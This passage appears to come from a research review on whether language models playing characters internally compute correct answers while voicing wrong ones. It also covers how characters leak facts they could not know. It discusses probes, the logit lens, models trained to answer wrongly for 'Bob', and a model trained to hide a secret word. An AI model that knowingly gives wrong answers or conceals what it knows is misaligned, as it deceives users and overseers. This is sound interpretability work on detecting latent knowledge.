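This asymmetry fits the Wharton results, in which toddler characters often did worse and expert characters did not consistently do better. The effect also depends on the kind of question. Meincke notes that a lawyer and a doctor both know the capital of the United Kingdom, so on easy facts a character's profession doesn't help the model predict the answer. When a question is too hard for the model, making the character an expert can't supply the missing answer.

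The formula doesn't explain why an expert description would make a model less accurate. Milička and colleagues suggest that a model told to imitate a human expert should also imitate human limitations. A chat model that knows more facts than any individual would then lose accuracy to match the specialist it plays. But this can't explain the dice example, because no competent mathematician would count nine outcomes below 3. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the description shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Longer descriptions do more harm, which fits this explanation but would also fit a simpler one, that irrelevant text distracts the model.

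To test whether post-training is the reason, researchers would need to give the same questions and expert descriptions to a base model and to the chat model made from it. If it is, describing the speaker as an expert should improve the answers, compared with those of an unnamed speaker, more in the base model than in the chat model, provided the network can answer the questions. None of these studies made that comparison.

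## Whether the model works out the right answer before writing the wrong one

When Sam says that 17 and 25 make 32, the network may have worked out 42 and then changed it, or it may never have worked out 42 at all. It might also work out 42 and 32 side by side and then favour the answer that suits Sam. These possibilities would look different inside the network, but the experiments with simulated children and experts can't distinguish them because they record only what the characters say.

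| How the network reaches 32 | Is 42 present as Sam answers? | What would happen if researchers erased 42? |
|---|---|---|
| It works out 42, then takes away the carried ten | Yes | Sam would stop saying 32 |
| It works out both numbers and picks one | Yes | Sam would still say 32 |
| It adds the columns without carrying | No | There would be nothing to erase |

### What the answers alone can show

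If John had got only 4 of his 32 questions about parentheses right, his answers would almost certainly have depended on the strings. A guesser would do this badly only about once in 100,000 attempts, because only 41,449 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible patterns of right and wrong answers contain four or fewer right ones. Reversing John's answers would have given 28 right ones.

The network could produce such a score without counting. Every balanced string starts with an opening parenthesis and ends with a closing one. If most of the unbalanced strings in the test break this pattern, as `) (` does, a network could judge each string by its first and last symbols, give the opposite answer, and be wrong nearly every time. A tester can remove this clue with pairs such as `( ( ) ) ( )` and `( ) ) ( ( )`. Both strings start and end correctly and have three parentheses of each kind, but only the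 first is balanced. If John still scored far below chance on many such pairs, his answers would be hard to explain unless the network was doing something close to counting.

This argument works best for yes-or-no questions, where the wrong answer is the opposite of the right one. But Sam can reach 32 by a faulty method that never produces 42, so even a pupil who always says 32 gives no evidence that 42 was active in the model. A score near half, such as John's 18, doesn't show whether the model worked out the right answers.

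The model's probabilities can reveal more than its answers. Suppose pupils like Sam get this kind of sum right 10% of the time. A good predictor must then give 42 a probability of about 0.10, so it has to distinguish 42 from the numbers that pupils rarely say. If 42 gets 0.10 while 41 and 43 get almost nothing, and the same happens for many other sums, the model represents the right answers even on runs where the program draws a wrong one. But if the pupil never gives the right answer, a predictor can be accurate without working it out.

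### Two ways to read a network

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, a fixed final step turns the list into probabilities for the next token. A method called the logit lens applies this final step early, to the list as it stands after an intermediate layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ))

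Here h_ℓ is the list, LayerNorm rescales it, W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If 42 is the most probable token after layer 15 and 32 is the most probable after layer 30, the layers in between changed the prediction.

The other method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the list as its input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using examples whose answers they know, then test the probe on new examples. Karvonen's classifiers were probes of this kind, as were those of Gekhman and colleagues.

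Halawi and colleagues point out that a successful probe is often weak evidence. The list of numbers it reads is so long that it may find the right answer there even if the network doesn't use it. An answer that appears through the logit lens is in a form the network's final step can read, so the network is more likely to use it. But the lens can miss an answer that the middle layers store in another form.

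### Right answers that fade in the later layers

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to look inside models as they imitated false examples, such as lists that label every vegetable a sport. They tested 11 models (eight base models and three trained further to follow instructions) on 14 classification tasks. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. It then diverged sharply, continuing to rise with correct examples but falling with false ones. In GPT-J, this divergence happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two tasks.

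GPT-J's average accuracy after false examples was 37.4%. Removing everything after layer 16 raised it to 47.7%. After correct examples, the same removal lowered accuracy only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing only the late attention heads helped almost as much as removing the whole layers, while removing only the other late components made little difference. The late layers were therefore making GPT-J less accurate after false examples, mainly because their attention heads brought in information from those examples.

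To check whether the models had just learned that the labels had swapped meanings, the team replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in a task about film reviews. With the new labels, the middle layers no longer did better than chance after false examples. Their earlier accuracy had depended on the ordinary meanings of the words, which the examples contradicted.

This is direct evidence that base models can override a right answer, but the size of the effect varied. Removing late layers raised the accuracy of GPT-NeoX, a larger base model, only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error. In Llama 2, the prediction after layer 19 was more accurate than the final one on all 14 tasks. Even in GPT-J, 47.7% is well short of the 65.5% it reached with good examples, so the late layers often overrode only a leaning towards the right answer. The prompts were also just lists,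 with no characters in them.

### Models trained to answer as Alice or Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied a case closer to Sam's. They trained each of eight base models separately on 12 tasks, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, the model judged whether a stated sum was true. Bob believed that the first digit of the result should be one higher, so for 17 + 25 he would accept 52 and reject 42.

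The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the model's answer is correct, and then applied them to prompts with Bob, where it is wrong. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would match Bob's wrong answer, and one that had learned to detect the truth would match the correct one. Probes in the middle layers mostly matched the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes matched Bob's.

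The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a true item above a false one. They compared this score with a low mark, set by a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and a high mark, set by a probe trained on the truth with Alice. The best method, which looks at the network's state after each possible answer has been added to the prompt, covered 89% of the distance between the two marks. It covered 75% when trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. A probe that read the network's state just before the network answered covered 81%.

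Unsurprisingly, the network had the right answer in the addition task. The prompt states the sum before the name, so the network processes the sum before it can tell whether Alice or Bob will judge it. Bob's mistake also starts from the true result, so it is hard to imitate without working out that result.

Another task gives better evidence. The prompt starts with the name and then asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", so the network could write his answer without comparing the sentences. Yet the probe that read the network just before the answer covered 97% of the distance, so the network apparently compared them anyway. For science questions, where Bob accepts any answer that appears in an accompanying passage, the figure was 69%.

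Before running their experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered several ways a network might store what Alice and Bob know. Under their "chameleon" hypothesis, the network represents the truth, or a typical speaker's view, in every context and then adjusts its output to fit the current speaker. If that holds for Sam, the network represents 42 whenever he says 32. The results are consistent with this hypothesis, but the training may partly explain them. The researchers made small changes to models that had already learned a great deal, and the easiest way to produce Bob's mistakes may have been to keep the existing calculation and alter its result. A base model that learned about struggling pupils from its original training text might handle them differently. The researchers warn that their finding may not extend to ordinary models, since no network has room to keep every possible speaker's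 knowledge ready in every context.

### A network that works out both answers

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* avoids this difficulty with an experiment on a small network trained from scratch. The network learned to predict equations written by several invented agents, and each equation began with a label identifying its agent. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, while its false meaning might be subtraction, which gives 1. Some agents mostly used the true meanings and others mostly used the false ones.

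The researchers trained one probe to find the true answer and another to find the false one from the network's state at the equals sign, before it wrote anything. They tested four agents on an operator they had never used in training. For the least truthful agent, the probes found the true answer 92.7% of the time and the false one 96.4% of the time. For the most truthful agent, the figures were 100% and 79.3%. Similar probes trained to find the result of an unrelated operation were right only 24–48% of the time, so the probes were not simply doing the arithmetic. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* concludes that the network computes both answers and then selects one to suit the agent.

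But the network needed to compute both answers to give each the right probability, because even the untruthful agents could use a true meaning up to 20% of the time. The result doesn't show what happens with an agent who is never right. The two answers were also equally easy to compute, whereas getting Sam's sum right takes an extra step.

The same researchers found something similar in Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They trained it further on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from the same set rose from 39% to 74%, while the same amount of training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement. Alpaca can't have learned the new answers from the unrelated ones, so the training probably changed which of its existing answers it gave. Part of the gain may have come from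 learning to answer "no" more often, since that is often the correct answer in this set. The result shows that Alpaca could retrieve the right answers after training, but not that they were active when it gave wrong ones earlier.

### Changing what the network represents

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Karvonen did this with his chess networks, where his probes read the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. He erased from the larger network's internal state a piece that it was about to move, but left the written moves unchanged. After the erasure, 92% of the network's next moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 40.5% when he left its internal state alone. The network was therefore using the internal board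 that the probes had found to choose its moves.

Karvonen had earlier made the network play better by adding a skill vector. When he subtracted the vector instead, the network's score from the normal starting position fell from 69.6% to 11.9%, though more than 98% of its moves were still legal. It played far worse but still tracked where the pieces were, much as Sam can read the digits of a sum and still get the sum wrong.

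Even when it plays weakly, the network seems to compute much of what it needs for stronger play before its last few layers. After 20 random moves, adding a similar vector only at layers 13 to 15 of the 16-layer network raised its score from 16.7% to 42.2%, almost as much as the best method did. The earlier layers did the same computation with and without the vector, so they must have supplied most of what the stronger play required. Karvonen suggests that the network works out a range of possible moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that this estimate affects its choice of move near the end of the network. He did not look for the stronger move inside the network as it wrote the weaker one, so the last layers may still have computed part of the stronger move.

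Mallen and colleagues found a gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output. They took each probe's direction, the line in the network's internal state along which the probe measures truth, and reflected the state about its average along that line. If a probe has weights w of length 1 and the average state is μ, a state h becomes

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w

so that a state on the "true" side moves to the "false" side. Directions found by subtracting the average state for false items from the average for true ones changed the models' answers much more than directions found by logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe. Changes in the middle layers, where the probes were best at contradicting Bob, had relatively small effects. A right answer that a probe can read there may therefore play little part in the answer that Bob gives.

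### Role-play in chat models

Many characters are wrong because they hold false beliefs. To write them well, a model needs to keep their beliefs separate from the facts, as in the story of Maxi and his chocolate. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that models have internal representations that do this, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism for tracking such beliefs. A model that represents a character's point of view may still write lines that violate it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) found that most models correctly state what a character perceives but still let him use facts hidden from him.

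The most direct test with prompted characters comes from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had two chat models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. For each character, they collected false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scored the statements using probes trained to tell true statements from false ones, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

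Describing the character to Llama made it give his identity in every test but changed its internal representation of truth very little. Training on 300 answers written in character also changed it little. The character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the scale, to 0.43, while true statements that people of his time accepted scored 0.86. When questioned about a false claim it had made in character, the trained model stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time.

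More thorough training had a larger effect. Training the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on descriptions of itself as that character raised the false beliefs by 0.124, and the model defended them 62.3% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, was for false statements about historical atrocities in models that showed emergent misalignment, a broad turn towards harmful views that can follow narrow training. Results from prompted characters therefore don't reliably predict how trained ones will behave.

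For Sam, these results favour the view that playing a part leaves the model's own grasp of the facts largely intact. The probe showed that the network could still recognise an old error while in character. It didn't show that the modern fact was active while Darwin was answering, because the researchers probed complete statements that they had placed in the user's message. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how well it fits with other statements, instead of whether the model takes it to be true. The role did affect the scores somewhat. False statements that the character would have believed consistently scored higher, relative to their starting point, than false statements he would have rejected.

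Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give more reason for caution. They trained a probe on another chat model, Gemma 3 27B, to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about basic science. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers, the probe's results reversed too, so that wrong answers scored as factual. The model presumably still had to work out the right answer to give its opposite, but anyone relying on this probe would have concluded that it hadn't.

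When the researchers also trained the probe on opposite-day examples, they found a direction that tracked the facts under both instructions. This supports the idea that the right answer stays available when a prompt asks for the wrong one. But the improved probe also failed when the researchers gave the model a finished conversation in which an assistant comes to claim that it is conscious, and another in which an assistant discusses chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe's scores reversed on questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same on basic science questions. A science-fiction story presented plainly as a story had a much weaker effect.

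The reversal could mean that the network now represented the false claims as true. It could also mean that the probe had been tracking what the assistant would maintain, and that the network still represented the truth in a form the probe couldn't detect. The results don't show which explanation is right.

It is not clear why the historical characters' beliefs barely changed when the assistant's claims about itself reversed. The length of the conversation may matter, or a model may treat questions about the assistant's own nature differently from questions about aether. The position of the statements is a less likely reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they scored statements in the model's own turn. Sam's sum doesn't fit neatly into either case, because it is a basic fact like those in the science questions but is also the subject of the conversation.

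### Errors that need no character

Finding the right answer inside the network while John gives the wrong one would not show that playing John caused the error, because the same thing can happen when a model isn't playing a character. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters produce balanced parentheses. Some components reliably favoured the correct token while others favoured wrong ones, and the models failed when the unreliable components outweighed the reliable ones. Adjusting the components' influence raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%.

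In other cases, the model never works out the right answer. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) examined the errors of small networks trained on artificial school mathematics problems. Many errors began with an internal mistake about which quantities the problem required, or which ones the network was ready to calculate. Probes could detect some of these mistakes before the network wrote the first step of its solution. Restoring a suppressed answer would not help such a network, because its plan was already wrong.

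To show that the character matters, researchers would have to compare speakers, such as a mathematician and a struggling pupil answering the same question. If the right answer is equally readable in the network for both, but only the pupil answers wrongly, some step between that answer and the output depends on the speaker. If it is readable only for the mathematician, the pupil's description may have stopped the network from working it out.

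### Whether today's tools could settle John's case

Researchers could now run most of this comparison on a model whose parameters are public. They could give a base model two versions of John's lesson, one with a struggling pupil and one with a capable pupil, and ask both about matched strings such as `( ( ) ) ( )` and `( ) ) ( ( )`. They would train a probe on the capable pupil's answers, apply it to John's, and use control probes to make sure that the first probe wasn't checking the parentheses itself. They could then replace the parts of the network's state that encode John's poor record with those from the other lesson. If John began to answer correctly while the earlier layers' computation stayed the same, that would mean the network had already largely worked out the answer and John's character had been suppressing it.

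Researchers can also recover specific words that a model leaves unstated, which matters for sums with many possible answers. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word with the logit lens and with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's state into simpler components. Methods that used only the model's replies also worked. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes newer methods that train a separate decoder to interpret a network's internal state. These might make John's state easier to read, but a decoder that can check parentheses could work out the answer itself instead of reading it from that state.

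None of these experiments tested a base model while it was writing a wrong answer for a character created only by a prompt. Halawi and colleagues studied base models without characters, Mallen and colleagues trained their characters into the models, and both 2026 role-play studies used chat models.

Only OpenAI could examine the run that Yudkowsky asked about in his bounty, and even a clear result would not settle whether the model gave the wrong answer "deliberately". *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that an internal state can carry information without being a belief. Finding that the network had counted John's parentheses correctly would therefore not show that it believed one answer and chose to have him give another.

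## Characters who reveal what they could not know

John may have got answers wrong that the model could have got right. A character can also make the opposite mistake by using a fact that the model knows but the character could not. For example, a medieval knight might explain how a smartphone works, or a guard might repeat a conversation held behind a soundproof door. Such leaks matter for Sam's sum because a model can write an ignorant pupil convincingly only if it keeps what the pupil doesn't know out of his lines.

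The knight and the guard reveal facts from different sources. The model learned about smartphones in training, so it can explain them even if the prompt contains only the knight's name and a question. The conversation that the guard repeats is in the prompt, because the model also has to write the people behind the door. Deleting that conversation would leave the guard with nothing to repeat, but no edit to the prompt would remove what the model learned about smartphones.

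*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in calling such errors "character hallucination", and cites *Character-LLM* (Shao and colleagues, 2023), a paper about training models to play roles. TimeChara (Ahn and colleagues, 2024) tests characters at a particular point in a story. A hero in the third chapter, for example, should not know how the book ends.

### Speech that a character could not hear

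Video games with AI characters often keep a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. The game passes this record to the model that writes a character's lines, so the model has information that the character lacks. Zhang wrote 480 short scenes of this kind to measure how often characters reveal this extra information. Psychologists call the human version of this problem the "curse of knowledge". People find it hard to set aside what they know when thinking about someone who knows less.

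In one scene, Alex says that the glove is in the church. The prompt includes this sentence and a label stating that Mira cannot hear it. Mira's companion then asks what she has found out about the item and its location. If she mentions a church, she might just be guessing, so each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. Zhang scores each reply as

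net use = I(own fact) − I(twin's fact)

where I is 1 if the reply names the object or the place and 0 if it names neither. The average over all replies, in percentage points, measures the leak. Guesses cancel out, as the table shows.

| What Mira says | Score when the glove is in the church | Score when the broom is in the stairwell | Net use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats Alex's words in both scenes | 1 | 1 | 100 points |
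| Repeats them only in the first scene | 1 | 0 | 50 points |
| Suggests the church in both scenes | 1 | −1 | 0 points |
| Says in both that she heard nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small chat model, had Mira repeat Alex's words in both scenes. Each time she claimed to have heard him, though he wasn't speaking to her directly. When Zhang asked the same model in a separate call whether Mira had heard the sentence, it answered no.

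This was typical of the first part of the study, in which 11 chat models with publicly available parameters played characters from a role-playing game. Net use was 67 points when the speech was in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish and the character spoke none of them, and 72 points when it was in English but the character couldn't hear it. No model scored below 45 points in either condition. When noise replaced the speech, only 0.3% of replies named the right object or place, so the characters were taking their facts from the speech.

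Most of the models could state the limits on a character's knowledge, even though they broke those limits when writing the character. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models correctly identified that the character would not understand in at least 87% of scenes. Net use in the correctly identified scenes was still 68 points. One character complained of not understanding a word, then added that it was something about the parking lot. For unheard speech, two models often misread the label, so some of their leaks came from misunderstanding the scene.

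Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said, 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next. Characters therefore volunteered hidden facts even when nobody asked for them.

Larger models in the same family often leaked more. With foreign speech, net use rose from 14 points for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points for one with 9 billion. The smallest models may have leaked less because they understood less of the speech.

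A second set of scenes added actions that the character could not see and private messages that she could not read. In 96 of these scenes, with invented characters, net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for foreign speech, 61 for hidden actions and 72 for private messages. The hidden facts also affected what characters did. In a test of four models, characters choosing between two places to search were 49 to 63 points more likely to choose a place when the hidden fact was changed to point to it.

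### The same limit in a different layout

Zhang also tested six proprietary models, and five of them rarely leaked. Net use never exceeded 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.7, 5.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5, or 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 points in one condition, and in another it fell from 26 to 3 when it had more room to reason. All six models still used speech the character could hear and understand in at least 99% of replies, so they weren't avoiding leaks by having characters say nothing.

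Size alone doesn't explain why these models did better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model with public parameters, scored 71 points for foreign speech and 78 for unheard speech, about the same as the small models.

The same model may reveal a secret with one prompt but not with another. Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech was 51 points in the first set of scenes but no more than 4 in the second, although both sets stated that the character couldn't hear. To find the reason, Zhang moved features of the first set's prompts into the second set's prompts one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma-4-31B's net use from 0 to 62 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the description of the character mattered more. Changing it raised net use from 9 to 68 points, though neither this change nor the new layout affected what the character could hear.

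When Zhang changed the layout, the character description, the question and the general instructions all at once, average net use for the 11 public models rose from 64 to 97 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point. A tester who tried only one layout could easily have misjudged Gemma-4-31B.

The proprietary results come from single runs and only one of the companion's questions. Each scene is short and contains one hidden fact. Keeping several secrets among many characters over a long story may be harder, even for the models that did well here.

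### Showing the model only what the character perceives

Telling the models that the character knows only what she could perceive and understand was a partial fix. It lowered net use by about 20 points, but it also made characters 9 points less likely to pass on speech they were free to repeat.

Reasoning before replying did little to help most of the models. Across seven models, it changed net use of foreign speech by less than 1 point. Net use of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash revealed more information from foreign speech when it reasoned. In one case, it noted that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, then had him say where the wallet was.

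A two-step prompt worked better, in which the model first had to list what the character could perceive and understand, and then answer from that list. This cut net use of hidden facts by 65% on average and barely reduced the use of permitted facts. Four models wrote accurate lists and then revealed almost none of the hidden facts. But GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden facts in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, so answering from the list could not keep them secret.

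The most reliable remedy was to remove the hidden facts before the model saw the prompt. A program replaced each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as Alex putting something away. Average net use of the hidden facts across the 11 models fell from 61 points to zero, and characters were as likely as before to use permitted facts. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned its visible part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the program replaced the event.

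In the story of Linda and David, this would mean removing David's ambition from the prompt whenever the model writes Linda. Someone must first correctly record who knows what, which is easier in a game than in a novel. The method also removes facts only from the prompt, so it could not stop the knight from explaining smartphones.

### Shakespeare and the chess player

Han and colleagues studied facts learned in training with a test built around 40 real and fictional characters from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Historical characters answer questions about modern things, such as smartphones, and about modern people or fictional characters. The test distinguishes between a model recognising the limits of a character's knowledge and keeping to them.

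For example, a model playing William Shakespeare says whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, still as Shakespeare, it answers a multiple-choice question about who taught her chess. The options include the true answer, Mr. Shaibel, and "I cannot answer that question", which is the right choice for Shakespeare. In a third run, the model plays Beth and says who taught her. If it says that Shakespeare does not know Beth, but names Mr. Shaibel both as Shakespeare and as Beth, then it recognised the limit of Shakespeare's knowledge, had the fact itself and still revealed it through him.

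GPT-4o recognised 91.3% of the limits but abstained correctly in only 18.9% of cases. The other five models also recognised limits more often than they kept to them. The last column below shows, for questions about particular people only, how often a model recognised the limit but answered anyway, and how many of those answers were true. The totals are calculated from the percentages that Han and colleagues report.

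| Model | Limits recognised | Correct abstentions | True answers among those given despite a recognised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 60 of 571 (11%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 519 of 643 (81%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 388 of 407 (95%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 243 of 446 (54%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 234 of 390 (60%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 101 of 220 (46%) |

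When GPT-4o failed to abstain, it therefore mostly did not leak the true answer. In about nine out of ten of these cases, it had Shakespeare or another character give a false answer. Choosing at random among the four answers would have produced the true one 25% of the time, so GPT-4o seems to have avoided it. This may be because the prompt asked for the answer the character would most likely give, and a false answer sounded more like something Shakespeare would say. Shakespeare still wrongly claims to know about Beth's childhood, but he makes up a fact instead of revealing one.

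GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both revealed things their characters could not know. When playing the person in question, GPT-5.5 confirmed 510 of its 519 true answers, and Gemini confirmed all 388 of its own. GPT-5.5 answered every question about a person it had said the character didn't know. But on only 4.5% of the questions about modern things did it recognise a limit to the character's knowledge and answer anyway.

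Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to hold back than general modern ideas. The wording of the questions may also matter, because a question about what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies is addressed to him, while a question about who taught Beth Harmon chess sounds like a quiz.

GPT-4o's correct abstentions on these questions rose from 10.4% in separate runs to 80.6% when the same conversation already included its answer that the character didn't know the person. Han and colleagues caution that it may have been staying consistent with that answer. A text predictor should behave this way, since a line in which Shakespeare says he has never heard of Beth is strong evidence about what he will say next. So the improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o would keep to what the character knows if nobody had asked about it first.

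Another weakness is that "no" is always the right answer to the questions about recognition, and abstaining is always right in the multiple-choice questions, so a model that always claimed not to know would get a perfect score. A fair test also needs questions that the character can answer.

### What Dr. Seward could have learned

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying in Character*, built a benchmark from eight novels, with 2,442 questions that a character could answer at a given point in the story and 1,944 that the character should decline. In *Dracula*, for instance, Dr. Seward can say where his escaped patient went because he found him there, but he can't say whom Lucy has been imitating in private because she wrote about it only in her diary.

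The chat model GPT-5-mini played the characters. With only a description of the character, it correctly answered 36.4% of the answerable questions and declined 38.2% of the others, all of which it should have declined. Tang and colleagues then tried three common retrieval methods, in which software searches the novel and adds relevant information to the prompt. Correct answers rose to between 64% and 66%, but correct refusals fell to between 9% and 11%, below the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five options.

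Tang and colleagues' system gives each character memories of the scenes they took part in and labels every other fact with the characters who could know it. With it, GPT-5-mini answered 68.1% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 81.2% of the rest. When the team kept the facts but stopped filtering them by character, correct answers fell to 55.0% and refusals to 49.8%. With random labels, refusals stayed high at 77.2%, but correct answers fell to 30.5% because characters lost access to facts they should have known.

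The system has an advantage in this comparison because the benchmark uses the same kind of label to decide which questions a character should decline. Its score shows how well filtering can work when the labels are right, and Tang and colleagues checked the labels by hand. As with GPT-4o's Shakespeare, a character that fails to decline a question does not necessarily leak knowledge. For example, an earlier system had Dr. Seward say that Lucy was imitating Mr. Swales, when she was actually imitating Mina.

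### Telling a model to forget everything after a date

The knight's problem also affects researchers who want to test whether models can predict events. A model that has read about last year's share prices can't fairly forecast them, so some researchers tell it to act as if its knowledge ended earlier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that three chat models followed such instructions successfully on about 82.5% of direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who was president of the United States, and on 70.0% of questions about words whose meanings had changed.

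The success rate was only 19.2% when the answer depended on a later event that the question didn't mention. For example, one question had a 2018 cutoff and asked when the Tokyo Olympics took place. The model should answer 2020, the year scheduled at the time, but if it uses information about the pandemic, it will answer 2021. To avoid this error, the model has to detect that its answer depends on something it is supposed to have forgotten.

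Models trained to reason at length did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of them, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in this way. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that telling an ordinary chat model to think step by step could make it worse. GPT-4o's score on indirect questions fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning brings up later facts. Having GPT-4o restate its cutoff in a short sentence before answering instead raised its score to 64.6%.

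Success rates depend heavily on how researchers choose and present the questions. GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of indirect questions in the 2025 tests and on 57% in tests by Asai and colleagues, who used a selection of the same questions, the same basic instruction and the same measure. Differences between prompts within one study are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

Asai and colleagues also checked that the model could recall the facts it was supposed to ignore. They chose 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly, set a cutoff between zero and nine years before each one, and asked whether the event had ever happened. With the basic instruction, the model correctly answered no 72% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.5% when the model restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts from before it. The remaining failures can't be due to ignorance of the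 events. But the correct answer to every question with a cutoff was no, so these scores don't show whether the model would still recall events from before the cutoff.

### Models that never read about the future

A model can't reveal a fact it never learned. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM only on English text from 1700 to 1913. Similar projects include Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and the Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which learned from text written before 1918. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff, distinguishes such models from MonadGPT, which has no such cutoff because it is a modern model with further training.

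Luo and colleagues tested models for knowledge of events after their training cutoffs by measuring log loss per byte on descriptions of events between 1700 and 2025. Models trained on old text had higher losses for events after their cutoffs, while the losses of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed comparatively flat. This suggests that the cutoffs worked overall, although individual leaks may not show up in an average.

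Later facts can still get into a model trained on old texts. Scanned books contain library stamps and modern catalogue notes, and a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie, a model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936, though he was first elected in 1932.

Post-training can also introduce later knowledge, because developers often use a modern model to write the example replies. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted an example only if the words of its reply came from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of grammatical words. A modern model wrote some of the questions, and people then checked them for later knowledge.

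Avoiding modern text can make a model less accurate. The base version of TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of elementary science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for a smaller modern base model, though the test's modern language may account for some of the difference.

A training cutoff only roughly limits what a character knows. A medieval knight written by TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, shouldn't be able to explain smartphones, but he might explain the telegraph. The cutoff also doesn't stop Mira from repeating Alex's words, because those are in the prompt.

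### Why the facts get through

The simplest explanation for Mira's leak, that the fact is in the prompt and the question invites it, is incomplete. Characters leaked most when the companion asked what the others had said, and GPT-5-mini declined fewer questions when retrieval added information from the novel. Copying from the prompt, which partly explains how models continue a run of wrong answers, would produce both results. But characters also leaked when the companion only asked what to do next, and most of the proprietary models did not reveal the secret when given the same text and question.

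Post-training may add to the problem by rewarding models for answering. A character who says she heard nothing gives the user no information. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in role-play training. When another language model scores the replies, longer ones with more facts can score higher for knowledge of the character, even when the extra facts are redundant.

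Liao and colleagues don't measure leaks, so their evidence is indirect. GPT-5.5's failure to abstain on questions about particular people fits the explanation. The proprietary models in Zhang's study are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because they are also chat models and most rarely leaked. Post-training can presumably teach a model either to answer or to hold back.

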